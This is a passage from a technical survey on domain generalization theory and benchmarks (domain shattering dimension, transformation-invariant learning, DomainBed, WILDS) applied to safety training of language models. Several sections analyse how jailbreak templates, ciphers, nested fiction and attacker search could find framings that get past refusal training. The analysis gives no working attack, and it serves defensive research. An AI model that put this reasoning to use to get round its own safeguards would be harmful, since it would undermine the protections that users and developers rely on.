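Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume a probability distribution $\mathcal{P}$ over a family of environments. The learner gets $n$ environments drawn independently from $\mathcal{P}$, with labeled data from each, and chooses one rule $f$ from a given class of candidates. A rule fails in an environment if its error rate there, $R^e(f)$, is above a threshold $\tau$. The aim is to keep the share of failing environments small:

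$$F_\tau(f) = \Pr_{e \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[R^e(f) > \tau\right]$$

A low average error across environments is not enough, because a rule with an average error of 25% could be perfect in three quarters of them and wrong every time in the rest.

The main assumption is that some candidate rule has an error below $\tau$, by a small margin, in every environment that $\mathcal{P}$ can produce. That rule needn't be the best one in any of them. Dwork and colleagues assume nothing about how the environments resemble each other, whereas the theorems on how many environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs assume linear or similarly structured features.

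Their learner picks the rule whose worst error over the sampled environments is lowest, which is the group DRO objective with the error rate as the loss. Pooled training minimizes average error instead, so it can pick a rule that does badly in many environments. Suppose one rule has 30% error in every environment, and another has 0% error in half of them and 50% in the other half. Pooled training picks the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%. The min-max learner picks the first if its sample includes at least one environment where the second has 50% error. Ten random draws include no such environment only about once in a thousand times.

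### A worked count

Suppose there are $2^{20}$ candidate rules, about a million, and that the learner can measure each rule's error in a sampled environment exactly. Take a rule that fails in more than 1% of all environments. It passes in a random environment with probability below 0.99, so it passes in all $n$ with probability below $0.99^n$, which is at most $e^{-0.01n}$. There are at most $2^{20}$ such bad rules. The probability that at least one of them passes everywhere is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a step known as the union bound. That sum is at most 5% when

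$$2^{20}\, e^{-0.01n} \le 0.05, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad n \ge \frac{20 \ln 2 + \ln 20}{0.01} \approx 1{,}686$$

With about 1,690 sampled environments, we can be 95% confident that any rule that passed in all of them fails in at most 1% of the population. By assumption, at least one rule passes everywhere, so the min-max learner will pick a rule that passed in every sampled environment. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the rules use intent, wording or something no human would think of.

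Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 environments, but lowering the failure limit from 1% to 0.1% requires ten times as many.

Most of the 1,690 environments are needed because the developer is choosing among a million rules. If the developer settles on a model first, regardless of its training environments or method, then 299 new random environments without a failure give the same 95% confidence, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. The environments have to be new, since a developer who adjusts the model after seeing the results is choosing among rules again.

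For neural networks, the formula gives a number too large to be useful. A network with a million adjustable 16-bit numbers can encode $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ rules, for which the formula gives about 1.1 billion environments. This is an upper limit that counts every rule as a separate chance of error, and the true requirement may be far lower.

Measuring errors also takes data. Dwork and colleagues show that if each estimate may be off by up to $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed per environment grows only with the logarithm of the number of environments. In the example, about 5,000 labeled requests per environment, or about eight million in total, are enough to put all the estimates within five percentage points of the true errors at once, again with 95% probability. If following intent has an error of 25% everywhere, as in the toy refusal example, the min-max learner's rule then has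 a true error of at most 35% in every sampled environment.

### The domain shattering dimension

Counting rules exaggerates the difficulty, because many rules pass and fail in the same environments. Dwork and colleagues replace the count with a quantity that depends on the rules and the environments together. A class of rules $\mathcal{H}$ shatters a set $S$ of environments, at threshold $\tau$ with margin $\alpha$, if for every subset $E$ of $S$ there is a rule $f_E$ in the class with

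$$R^e(f_E) < \tau - \alpha \ \text{ for } e \in E, \qquad R^e(f_E) > \tau \ \text{ for } e \in S \setminus E$$

The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set of domains that the class of candidate models shatters. If the class shatters twenty languages, then for any subset of them, some candidate model is safe in exactly those languages, so being safe in nineteen implies nothing about the twentieth.

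In the toy refusal example, where environments differ only in how often the wording is right, the dimension is 2. With $\tau = 35\%$ and a margin of five points, the class shatters a pair of environments where the wording is right 10% and 90% of the time. Following intent passes in both, following the wording passes only in the 90% one, doing the opposite of the wording passes only in the 10% one, and doing the opposite of intent fails in both. The class can't shatter three environments, because every rule's error is a linear function of the wording's reliability, and a linear function can't be low in the middle and high at both ends.

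If every environment is a mixture of the same $k$ fixed sources, each rule's error is linear in the mixing weights, so the dimension is at most $k$ for any number of rules, even with a very large model. The dimension can therefore be small either because the environments vary in simple ways or because the class of rules is small.

For a class with domain shattering dimension $d$, Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the min-max learner's rule satisfies

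$$F_\tau(\hat f) \le O\left(\frac{d \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

where $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. The proof is a refined union bound. Imagine drawing $2n$ environments and using a random half of them for training. A rule that fails in more than a share $\rho/4$ of the $2n$ environments passes throughout the training half with probability at most $(1-\rho/4)^n$. The bound then adds these probabilities over the distinct patterns of passing and failing, instead of over the rules, and the number of patterns is at most about $(2n)^{O(d\log 2n)}$. A finite class of $2^{20}$ rules has a dimension of at most 20, since shattering $d$ environments takes $2^d$ different rules.

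Dwork and colleagues construct a hard case in which even a cleverer learner can't improve on this by much. They start from $d$ environments that the class shatters and give each one a twin, made largely by flipping its labels, so that no rule can do well in both. The population contains one version of each pair, chosen at random. These environments are rare, and the rest are trivial. The learner can only guess which version is real for a pair it hasn't seen, so it has to see about half of the pairs. This takes at least $d/(16\rho)$ draws if it may fail in at most a share $\rho$ of environments. With $d = 20$ and $\rho = 1\%$, that is 125 environments.

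The lower bound holds for a slightly stricter error threshold than the upper bound, and it adds the flipped twins and one trivial environment to the family. Without some such addition, the bound would be false. For example, if no two environments share an input, one rule can be best in all of them, and a learner that knows the family can output that rule without seeing any data, even if the dimension is large.

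The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and it determines how many examples a learner needs within one environment. For a class with VC dimension $v$, the domain shattering dimension is at most a constant times $v \log(1/\alpha)$, and some classes reach this limit. Any class that is learnable from a finite number of examples in one environment is therefore also learnable from a finite number of random environments. This result gives little reassurance for language models, because the known bounds on a network's VC dimension grow with its number of parameters.

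The dimension can be much lower when environments are alike. The distance between two environments is defined here as the largest difference in error for any candidate rule that does well in at least one of them. If every environment in the family is within $\alpha/2$ of one of $k$ environments, the dimension is at most $k$. This is because two environments near the same center can't both belong to a shattered set, since no rule can pass in one by the full margin and fail in the other. If the right answer for each input is the same everywhere, and the probability of each input is always within about 10% of some base level, a rule with 30% error in one environment has at most about 37% in any other, so a single environment is nearly enough. This condition is weaker than the covering condition that Rosenfeld and colleagues reached for IRM, because the learner doesn't have to know which $k$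 environments form the cover, though it does have to draw enough environments at random.

A result for a related problem shows why the margin $\alpha$ matters. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) also draw environments at random, but their predictors may output several labels when unsure. They apply a hard pass/fail cutoff to a predictor's miss rate on the label it handles worst. With inputs of two or more dimensions, linear predictors can then shatter any number of environments, so no finite sample of environments gives a guarantee that holds for every population. The gaps between passing and failing can be arbitrarily small, which a fixed margin would prevent. They instead get a finite count by assuming that the inputs for each label are Gaussian and that their covariance changes between environments only by a scale factor. The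 number of environments needed then grows in proportion to the input dimension.

Nobody has a practical way to compute the domain shattering dimension of a language model over prompts. Dwork and colleagues say it is generally hard to compute, like the VC dimension. A developer can use the 299-environment test without knowing the dimension, but can't predict how many training environments a model will need to pass.

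### Random framings and chosen framings

For safety training, the assumptions that matter most are that future environments come from the same distribution $\mathcal{P}$ as the training environments and that failing in a small share of future environments is tolerable.

Developers rarely draw their lists of environments at random. They include the languages they have translators for and the jailbreaks that have already appeared. To follow the theory more closely, a developer could treat each user or conversation as an environment and sample from real traffic. If the developer uses a program to generate prompts, $\mathcal{P}$ is whatever that program produces, and the 1% refers to its output. If no environment is more than ten times as common in deployment as in $\mathcal{P}$, a failing share of 1% in $\mathcal{P}$ becomes at most 10% in deployment. But this limit doesn't cover a framing that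 has probability zero in $\mathcal{P}$, such as a cipher that someone invents after the model's release.

If 1% of framings fail, someone looking for a failure by trying framings at random finds one after about 100 attempts on average, and half of such people find one within 69. Someone who instead varies the framings that came close, or copies one from a forum, isn't sampling from $\mathcal{P}$, so the bound can't be used to estimate how long the search takes. Once a failing framing circulates, it can make up most of the harmful traffic even if it was one in a million in the population.

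The toy refusal example shows how the guarantee can hold while the model is unsafe. Suppose the wording is right 80% to 90% of the time in 99.5% of environments and only 10% of the time in the other 0.5%, the reversed environments. A list of 50 random environments has about a 78% chance of containing no reversed ones. In that case the min-max learner follows the wording, as group DRO does with A and B, and the model fails in only 0.5% of environments, which is within the 1% limit. But an attacker would use only the reversed environments, where the model makes the wrong decision 90% of the time. A list of 1,690 environments would almost certainly include a reversed one, and the learner would follow intent. If only 0.01% of environments were reversed, though, even that list would probably miss them.

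The threshold $\tau$ is another weak point, because the guarantee permits errors up to $\tau$ in the environments that pass. With $\tau = 35\%$, an attacker may succeed without finding a failing environment. For harmful requests $\tau$ would have to be close to zero, which requires a candidate model that is almost always right in every environment. Overall error is also the wrong measure when harmful requests are rare. If they make up 1% of traffic, a model that answers everything has an overall error of 1%, but its miss rate for the worst-handled label, the measure Tsibulsky and colleagues use, is 100%.

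### Known transformations instead of sampled environments

Other results assume that the learner knows the shifts between environments, rather than that the environments are sampled at random. Each shift is a transformation of the input that must leave the right answer unchanged. In image classification these might be rotations. For prompts they could be translation into French, encoding in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as plain text) or a role-play template.

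The usual way to use such knowledge is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples to the training set. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) analyzes when this improves accuracy on the original distribution. Augmentation helps if some candidate rule correctly labels all the original examples and all their transformed versions. In one of the paper's examples, a network is flexible enough to label each of the $n$ rotated versions of $k$ upright images separately. With augmentation, the relevant dimension falls from $nk$ to $k$, so the learner no longer needs examples for each rotation. Augmentation isn't optimal, though, because it uses the invariance only on the training examples. The optimal method also checks which predictions for a new input could stay the same across all its transformed versions.

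When no candidate rule is invariant, augmentation can hurt. Shao and colleagues construct a case that can be translated into refusals. Suppose the only candidate rules are "refuse if the wording is blunt" and "refuse if the wording is mild", and in the original data blunt requests are always harmful and mild ones never are. Ordinary training then needs only one example to find the correct rule. But if we add a copy of every request with its wording flipped and its label unchanged, each rule gets exactly half of the augmented data right, and the learner can't tell them apart unless it keeps track of which examples are original. In safety training this failure would at least expose a real problem, since both rules change their answer when a request is reworded.

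Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, aim at the worst case over a known set $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations. Their learner minimizes the largest error that any transformation in $\mathcal{T}$ produces on the training sample:

$$\min_f \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{1}\left[f(T(x_i)) \ne y_i\right]$$

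Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With enough examples, the rule's worst error over $\mathcal{T}$ is close to the best any candidate can achieve, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of transformations. A single request yields one example for every transformation, whereas learning from separate environments requires data from each.

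With $2^{20}$ candidate rules, estimates within five points at 95% confidence take about 3,500 requests for one transformation, 4,900 for a thousand and 6,300 for a million. Combining transformations therefore requires little extra data. Fifty transformations applied in sequences of up to three give about 128,000 combined ones, which need about 5,900 labeled requests. The computation depends on whether some rule is right under every transformation. If one is, training once on all the transformed copies is enough. Otherwise, Montasser and colleagues use a game in which an adversary repeatedly raises the weight of the transformations that cause the most errors and the learner retrains on the reweighted data. Their bound on the number of rounds is $8\ln|\mathcal{T}|/\varepsilon^2$, or about 22,000 retrainings for a thousand transformations and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

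This guarantee is also worst-case, so it fits an attacker better than random sampling does. But the attacker in this model has to choose one transformation before seeing the request. Suppose each of 100 jailbreak templates works on a different 1% of harmful requests. An attacker who can pick the template to suit each request always succeeds, while one who has to choose a template in advance succeeds 1% of the time. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is less general than robustness to attacks tailored to each input, but point out that it still covers attacks prepared in advance, such as a fixed prompt that works on many requests.

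Their argument that the set $\mathcal{T}$ has to be finite when the learner can only call an ordinary training procedure also has a parallel in safety. In their example, the transformations shift a number by 1, 2, 3 and so on. Training on any finite selection of shifts can return a rule that is right up to the largest shift in that selection and wrong beyond it. Similarly, a model that learns to refuse harmful requests nested inside one, two or three layers of fiction could still comply with a request nested inside four.

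Sometimes every candidate rule does badly on one of the transformations. If they all have 49% error on it, a rule with 1% error on the others has the same worst-case error as a rule with 49% error on everything, so the min-max objective can return either. Montasser and colleagues propose an alternative objective that maximizes the number of transformations with low error. This is sensible when a developer isn't sure which transformations belong in the set, but it allows high error on the hard ones, which an attacker would target.

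The safety analogue would be a library of programs that rewrite both harmful and harmless requests. Developers would train the model on the rewrites from whichever program currently does the most damage. Someone has to judge whether each program leaves the right answer unchanged, since adding "I'm a nurse" to a question about lethal doses may change what the model should say. Unlike IRM, this approach needs a description of every shift, and its guarantee covers only the programs in the library and their listed combinations.

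## Why do these methods often fail to beat pooled training?

The theorems so far give conditions under which a method that uses environment labels can do better than pooled training. On realistic data, researchers have mostly found a small advantage or none. Several explanations have been proposed, and they have different consequences for safety training.

### The DomainBed comparison

The finding goes back to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noticed that researchers tested each new algorithm on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings, any of which could explain a reported gain. They built DomainBed, a testbed that runs every algorithm under the same conditions. The first version compared nine algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) trained 58,000 networks with the final version, which compared fourteen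 algorithms, including pooled training, IRM, group DRO, V-REx and CORAL. CORAL penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of a network's features.

All seven datasets involve classifying images. Two are synthetic, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, and each environment in Rotated MNIST is a different angle of rotation. In the other five, the environments arise more naturally. PACS, for example, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all environments but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every environment. They gave each algorithm 20 random draws of its hyperparameters (settings that training doesn't learn, such as the learning rate or the weight $\lambda$ on a penalty) and repeated the whole study three times.

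With hyperparameters chosen on held-out data from the training environments, pooled training averaged 66.6% accuracy on the hidden environments. CORAL had the best average, 67.5%, while V-REx got 65.6%, IRM 65.4% and group DRO 64.8%. No improvement over pooled training was statistically significant at the 5% level. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no algorithm beats pooled training by more than one point, which is slightly too strong, because CORAL led by 1.8 points under one of their other rules for choosing hyperparameters.

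Their pooled training also did about as well as the best published results. Across the four datasets they compared, its accuracy averaged 81.9%, against 81.6% for the best earlier method on each dataset, although it scored lower on PACS (85.5% against 87.8%). Part of the reason was a larger network, since moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised accuracy by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead. Some earlier papers had used the smaller network, so their pooled baselines were weaker than they needed to be.

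Better tuning widened pooled training's lead over these methods. *ERM++* (2023) improves how pooled training uses its data, chooses among trained models and regularizes the weights. It beat standard pooled training by over 5% across five datasets. It also beat the best specialized methods of the time, with less computation.

### WILDS and later comparisons

DomainBed's shifts are partly artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would just collect labeled cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, and includes only shifts that substantially lower a model's performance. The table covers six of the ten. The column for familiar data reports pooled training without the shift, and the other columns report results on the shifted test data.

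| Task (what defines an environment) | Environments | Pooled, familiar data | Pooled | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumors in tissue images (hospital) | 5 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals in photographs (camera) | 323 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Activity of molecules (molecular scaffold) | 120,084 | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
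| Code completion (repository) | 8,421 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Product reviews (reviewer) | 2,586 | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Toxic comments (demographic group) | 16 | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The scores are accuracies, except for animals and molecules, which use other measures on a scale of 0 to 100. In the shifted columns, the score for reviews is the accuracy for a reviewer near the bottom of the range, and the score for comments is that of the group with the lowest accuracy.

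Pooled training had the best score on eight of the ten datasets, even though there was room for a better method. Its scores dropped sharply from familiar to shifted data, and not simply because the shifted data were harder. Where Koh and colleagues could train on a mixture that included the shifted environments, the same kind of model did well on both familiar and shifted data. On the molecule dataset, IRM scored more than ten points below pooled training.

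Koh and colleagues opened a public leaderboard so that others could try to beat pooled training. A year later, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark* (2021) added unlabeled data and tested methods that use it, including ones that learn domain-invariant features, with limited success. GOOD's *Leaderboard*, which covers a benchmark for graph data such as molecules, shows a similar pattern with larger hyperparameter searches and ten runs per result. On one split of its HIV dataset, pooled training scores 69.6, IRM 70.2, V-REx 69.3, group DRO 68.2 and CORAL 70.7, with standard deviations between 2 and 4. DANN, which trains a network to hide which environment its features came from, is an exception, leading by about three points on two other splits of the same data.

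By 2025, the standard view was that pooled training is hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes it that way on image benchmarks, on WILDS and in federated learning, where the data stay on many separate devices. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) lists seven studies from 2020 to 2023 in which pooled training or a simple variant was competitive. In 2025 experiments with ResNet-18, Yoshida and Slavakis found that IRMv1 performed about as well as pooled training on PACS (75.5% against 76.7%) and on another image dataset, VLCS (58.4% against 57.7%).

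The networks in these comparisons are small by current standards. Koh and colleagues used DistilBERT, a compact language model from 2019, for their text tasks. A chatbot that writes its own answers is a different kind of system, so the null result on these benchmarks is evidence about chatbots only to the extent that the reasons for it also apply to them.

### Tuning without the target environment

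One possible reason is that the methods work but developers can't tune them. In the toy refusal example, following the wording scores ten points higher on held-out requests from environments A and B, so a developer who tunes $\lambda$ on those requests will pick a small value and undo the method.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested three rules for choosing hyperparameters. The first uses held-out data from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn, trains on the others and averages the scores on the environments left out. The third, which they include as an "oracle", uses accuracy on the test environment, which a developer can't do in practice. The next table compares the first rule with the oracle. The averages over the six datasets other than Colored MNIST come from their published figures.

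| Method | Colored MNIST, training-environment tuning | Colored MNIST, oracle tuning | Other six, training-environment tuning | Other six, oracle tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 51.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| V-REx | 51.8 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 52.1 | 61.1 | 66.9 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 58.6 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

On Colored MNIST this explanation holds. With ordinary tuning, thirteen of the fourteen algorithms scored between 51.4% and 52.1%. The dataset has three environments, in which color matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. If the hidden environment is one of the first two, color matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training data, so even pooled training learns shape and gets about 75%. If the hidden environment is the third, every method learns color and gets about 10%. The average over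 the three environments is about 53%, close to the observed scores. With oracle tuning, IRM and V-REx score about ten points higher than pooled training.

Averaging also hides how much this matters. A method that fully solved the reversed case would gain about 65 points there, 22 points on the Colored MNIST average, and only 3 points on the average over all seven datasets.

On the other six datasets, the special methods still don't beat pooled training with oracle tuning. IRM stays almost four points behind. It does slightly worse than with ordinary tuning, probably because the oracle rule uses only the last checkpoint of each training run, which rules out early stopping.

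WILDS is a second test of the same explanation. Koh and colleagues tuned every method on environments that appear in neither training nor testing. In the animal dataset, for example, the training, validation and test photographs come from different cameras. This procedure is legitimate and rewards robustness to new environments, but pooled training still performed best.

Tuning on a left-out environment works only with many environments. Colored MNIST has three, so using one for testing and another for tuning leaves one for training, and IRM has nothing to compare it with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that this method did worse on several datasets than tuning on held-out data from the training environments, whereas Koh and colleagues found that validating on new environments did as well or better on WILDS. They suggest this is partly because WILDS has many more environments, which are also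 more similar to each other than cartoons and photographs are.

### Penalties that vanish in large networks

Group DRO stops helping once a large network fits its training data. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that IRMv1 has the same weakness, and the argument is short. Let $R$ be the loss in one environment and $g$ its slope with respect to the dummy multiplier $w$, so that the IRMv1 penalty is $g^2$. Suppose the slope changes by at most $L$ per unit of $w$. Moving $w$ downhill by $g/L$ then lowers the loss by at least $g^2/2L$. Since the loss can't fall below zero,

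$$g^2 \le 2LR$$

Once a network's training loss is close to zero in every environment, the IRMv1 penalty is also close to zero, whichever features the network uses. In one set of Colored MNIST experiments, the penalty approached zero over the last 50 epochs, while test accuracy lagged behind that of modified versions of IRMv1.

Those modified versions help show how much of the failure this weakness explains. Yoshida and Slavakis square the slope for each example before averaging, which gives a penalty at least as large as the original, and then extrapolate across environments as V-REx does. The variance version raised IRMv1's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS it reached 75.9%, still just below pooled training, and on VLCS it left IRMv1's 58.4% unchanged. Vanishing penalties are a real defect, but fixing them helped only a little on Colored MNIST, where IRMv1 already had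 a large advantage over pooled training, and made almost no difference on PACS and VLCS, where it had none.

### Too few environments, or the wrong ones

Vuong and colleagues attribute the gap between theory and practice to having too few environments. The guarantees assume many or very diverse environments, or knowledge of the target, but most image benchmarks have only three or four training environments. The thresholds for IRM in linear models, which can be dozens of environments, are consistent with this explanation.

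The WILDS results count against a simple version of this view. The code dataset draws on 8,421 repositories and the molecule dataset on 120,084 scaffolds (the cores of the molecules), yet IRM did worse than pooled training on both. The view could still hold if molecules have even more unstable dimensions than there are scaffolds, or if the scaffolds differ in ways that don't expose any unstable feature, but both possibilities are hard to test.

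The content of the environments seems to matter more than their number. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds one environment to Colored MNIST in two different ways. In the first version, color matches the label 70% of the time in the new environment, compared with 90% and 80% in the original two. All the standard methods still did far worse in the reversed environment than in the typical one. In the second version, color matches the label 20% of the time in the new environment, and most of that gap closed, including for pooled training. The pooled averages explain both results, as they did when environment C joined A and B in the toy example. On average, color matches the label 80% of the time in the first version, more often than shape does, and 63% of the time in the second, less often than shape does.

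Similar environments also hurt IRMv1 in a linear problem, where a large network can't be the cause. Yoshida and Slavakis used a problem with five causes and five effects of the answer, and made the two training environments more and more alike by bringing their noise levels from 0.2 and 2 to 0.2 and 0.6. IRMv1's error in the weights on the causes rose from 0.49 to 1.42. A model that gave the causes no weight would have an error of 1. Their modified penalty cut the error by 29% to 72%, with the smallest cut for the most similar environments.

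### Environments that pretraining has already covered

Nearly all these experiments start from a network pretrained on a huge collection of other data. If that collection contained sketches, then sketches are new only relative to the fine-tuning data, and pooled training may handle them with features the network already has.

The networks DomainBed used for the five natural datasets were pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, which may have helped pooled training. Its accuracy on PACS fits this explanation. Pooled training reached 97.2% when photographs were the hidden environment, compared with 84.7% for paintings, 80.8% for cartoons and 79.3% for sketches, though photographs may just be easier to classify. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that among pretrained networks, accuracy on new environments depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet. Their comparison of ResNet-18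 and ResNet-50 is consistent with that but can't settle the matter, because it varies the network's size and not the pretraining.

Modern models are pretrained on far more than ImageNet. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) points out that leaked test data often compromise domain generalization tests of models such as CLIP, which learns from images and captions collected from the web. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) measured the effect on ordinary test accuracy. A version of CLIP trained on the public web collection LAION was about 14 points more accurate on ImageNet test images that had leaked into its pretraining data than on those that had not. Some of this difference may arise because images copied around the web are easier to recognize.

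Leakage also shrinks the measured differences between methods. Suppose a domain generalization method is ten points more accurate than pooled training on unfamiliar images, but pretraining covered 80% of the test images and both methods get those right. The measured advantage is then only two points.

The problem extends to text. Researchers often test a base language model, which has been trained only to predict text, by showing it a few solved examples and then a question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models kept writing after their answer and reproduced, word for word, other questions from the same test set that were not in the prompt, along with the correct answers. The test set was most likely in their training data. Similarly, a jailbreak format held out of safety training may still be familiar from pretraining, so success on it is weak evidence that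 the model will handle a newly invented format.

Special methods may also do more harm when the model is pretrained. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* warns that forcing a pretrained model's representations to be the same in every domain could make it lose useful features. It recommends letting the model keep information about the domain but separating that information from the classification. This may partly explain why the strong penalties in DomainBed and WILDS so often hurt performance, but the comparisons there don't isolate this effect.

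### Benchmarks with no misleading feature

A method that removes unstable features can only help if unstable features do harm in the test environment. The toy refusal example makes it possible to say exactly when they do. Suppose that when the two cues conflict, a model follows the wording in a share $s$ of cases and the intent in the rest. In an environment where the wording is right with probability $r$, the model's accuracy is

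$$0.75\,r + 0.25\,r\,s + 0.75\,(1-r)(1-s)$$

Accuracy changes with $s$ at a rate of $r - 0.75$. In the pooled data from A and B, $r$ is 0.85, so relying more on wording raises accuracy. If $r$ is 0.8 in the test environment, relying more on wording raises accuracy there too. The models that do best in training then also do best in the new environment, and a method that removes wording loses five points, even though the wording is just as unstable as before. Relying more on wording raises training accuracy but lowers test accuracy only when $r$ in the test environment is below 0.75. At 0.1, a model loses 6.5 points for every tenth of the conflicts in which it follows the wording.

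We can test a benchmark by checking whether models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the test environment. If they do, the test environment probably doesn't contain a misleading feature, and pooled training should do best. DomainBed's natural datasets seem to show this pattern. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude from the effect of the larger network that better accuracy on familiar data is a dominant factor behind better accuracy in new environments.

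The design of the datasets supports the same reading. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably carries no information about how images relate to labels. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar point about other benchmarks. The satellite-image dataset in WILDS has different proportions of land uses in Africa than elsewhere, but its test images come from later years and don't reverse the associations in the training data. Waterbirds and CelebA contain strong spurious correlations but no new environment at test time. Colored MNIST has both strong spurious correlations and a new test environment, but *Spawrious* describes it as too simple to represent real backgrounds.

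This explanation fits the most evidence. It accounts for the failure of special methods on natural images even with oracle tuning, the small effect of repairing the IRMv1 penalty on PACS and VLCS, and the large differences on colored digits. It can't account for everything in WILDS, where pooled training loses a lot of accuracy under the shift but nobody has shown that a reversed shortcut is the cause. Images from a new hospital or camera may show things that the training data never contained, which an invariance penalty can't teach the model.

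### What the null result supports

Weak baselines produced some of the earlier gains, so a claim that a special method works needs a comparison with carefully tuned pooled training on the same network. On natural shifts without a known shortcut, nobody should expect an invariance penalty to help by default. With ordinary tuning, IRM, V-REx and group DRO each scored about seven points below pooled training on DomainNet, DomainBed's largest dataset.

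These failures don't show that pooled training is robust. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 93% to 70% at a new hospital is a poor tool, even if every alternative is worse. Shifts can also do more harm in combination. In the satellite dataset, accuracy differed between regions only when the test images also came from later years. A safety test that checks languages and formats one at a time could miss a similar interaction.

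Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's result doesn't show that better methods are impossible. They stress that a broad negative claim can't be proved and that theirs holds only for their setting. Their design also makes ties likely. Most of the algorithms become pooled training at certain hyperparameter settings, such as a penalty weight of zero, so a method that doesn't help can still match the baseline after tuning.

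It is unclear why pooled training does as well as it does. An older theory bounds a model's error in a new environment by its training error plus a measure of the distance between the environments. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab) tested this theory on a large number of pooled models trained on three datasets and found that it doesn't tightly explain the results. Other quantities, such as how uncertain the model's predictions are, predicted performance well but have no theory behind them.

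### Where special methods win

Group DRO's success in WILDS is on the toxic comments dataset, where the test environments are demographic groups that also appear in training, some of them small. It reached 70.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 56.0% for pooled training. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the extra weight it gives the minority group. CORAL and IRM also did well, but only because the implementation sampled the minority group more often, not because of their penalties. Group DRO's guarantee covers this case because the test groups appear in training, but its accuracy on the worst group was still 22 points below pooled training's average of 92.2%.

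The larger wins involve a reversed shortcut. On Colored FashionMNIST, a version of Colored MNIST with pictures of clothing, Yoshida and Slavakis measured 74.3% accuracy for IRMv1 and 28.4% for pooled training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested special methods on medical data with artificial shortcuts added. They gained significantly only when the correlation was so strong that pooled training relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it flipped. Even then, the special methods did much worse than pooled training on the data without the shortcut.

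Label noise fits the same pattern. *Understanding Domain Generalization* finds that random label errors make pooled training more vulnerable to spurious correlations and that some special methods resist this effect. Colored MNIST includes such noise by design, as does the toy example. If intent predicted the label correctly 90% of the time instead of 75%, pooled training would rely on intent without a special method, because wording is correct only 85% of the time in the training data.

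So when these methods beat pooled training in new environments, the unstable feature predicts the answer better than the stable one in the training data, and its relation to the answer reverses, or nearly reverses, at test time.

Ensembles and weight averaging improve on pooled training without a penalty that compares environments, so their gains aren't evidence for invariance. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, while weight averaging merges checkpoints from one training run into a single network. According to Vuong and colleagues, the weight-averaging method SWAD beats both pooled training and the invariance methods by a large margin on standard benchmarks. They argue that averaging encourages a model to keep all the information about the causal features, which invariance penalties can discard.

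Safety training may have more in common with Colored MNIST than with PACS. There is no reason to expect an ordinary shift from photographs to cartoons to reverse a shortcut, whereas an attacker who finds that a model reacts to blunt wording will write politely. The null result on natural images is therefore a weaker argument against special methods for safety than it first appears. But IRM and V-REx showed their advantage on Colored MNIST in DomainBed only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned them on the reversed environment. A developer's closest substitute for that environment is an attack that is already known. They could train on some families of jailbreaks, choose the penalty weight on a second group and measure success on a third, as Koh and colleagues did with cameras. The penalty weight would then be right only for future attacks that resemble the second group.

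## What happens when invariance objectives are added to safety training?

The benchmarks on which pooled training did well mostly involve image classifiers. Since 2023, researchers have added invariance objectives to safety training, and some report large gains. A gain can come from the objective or from extra data that the baseline lacked, so it matters what each comparison held constant and which distribution shifts it left out of training.

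### Early attempts with a variance penalty

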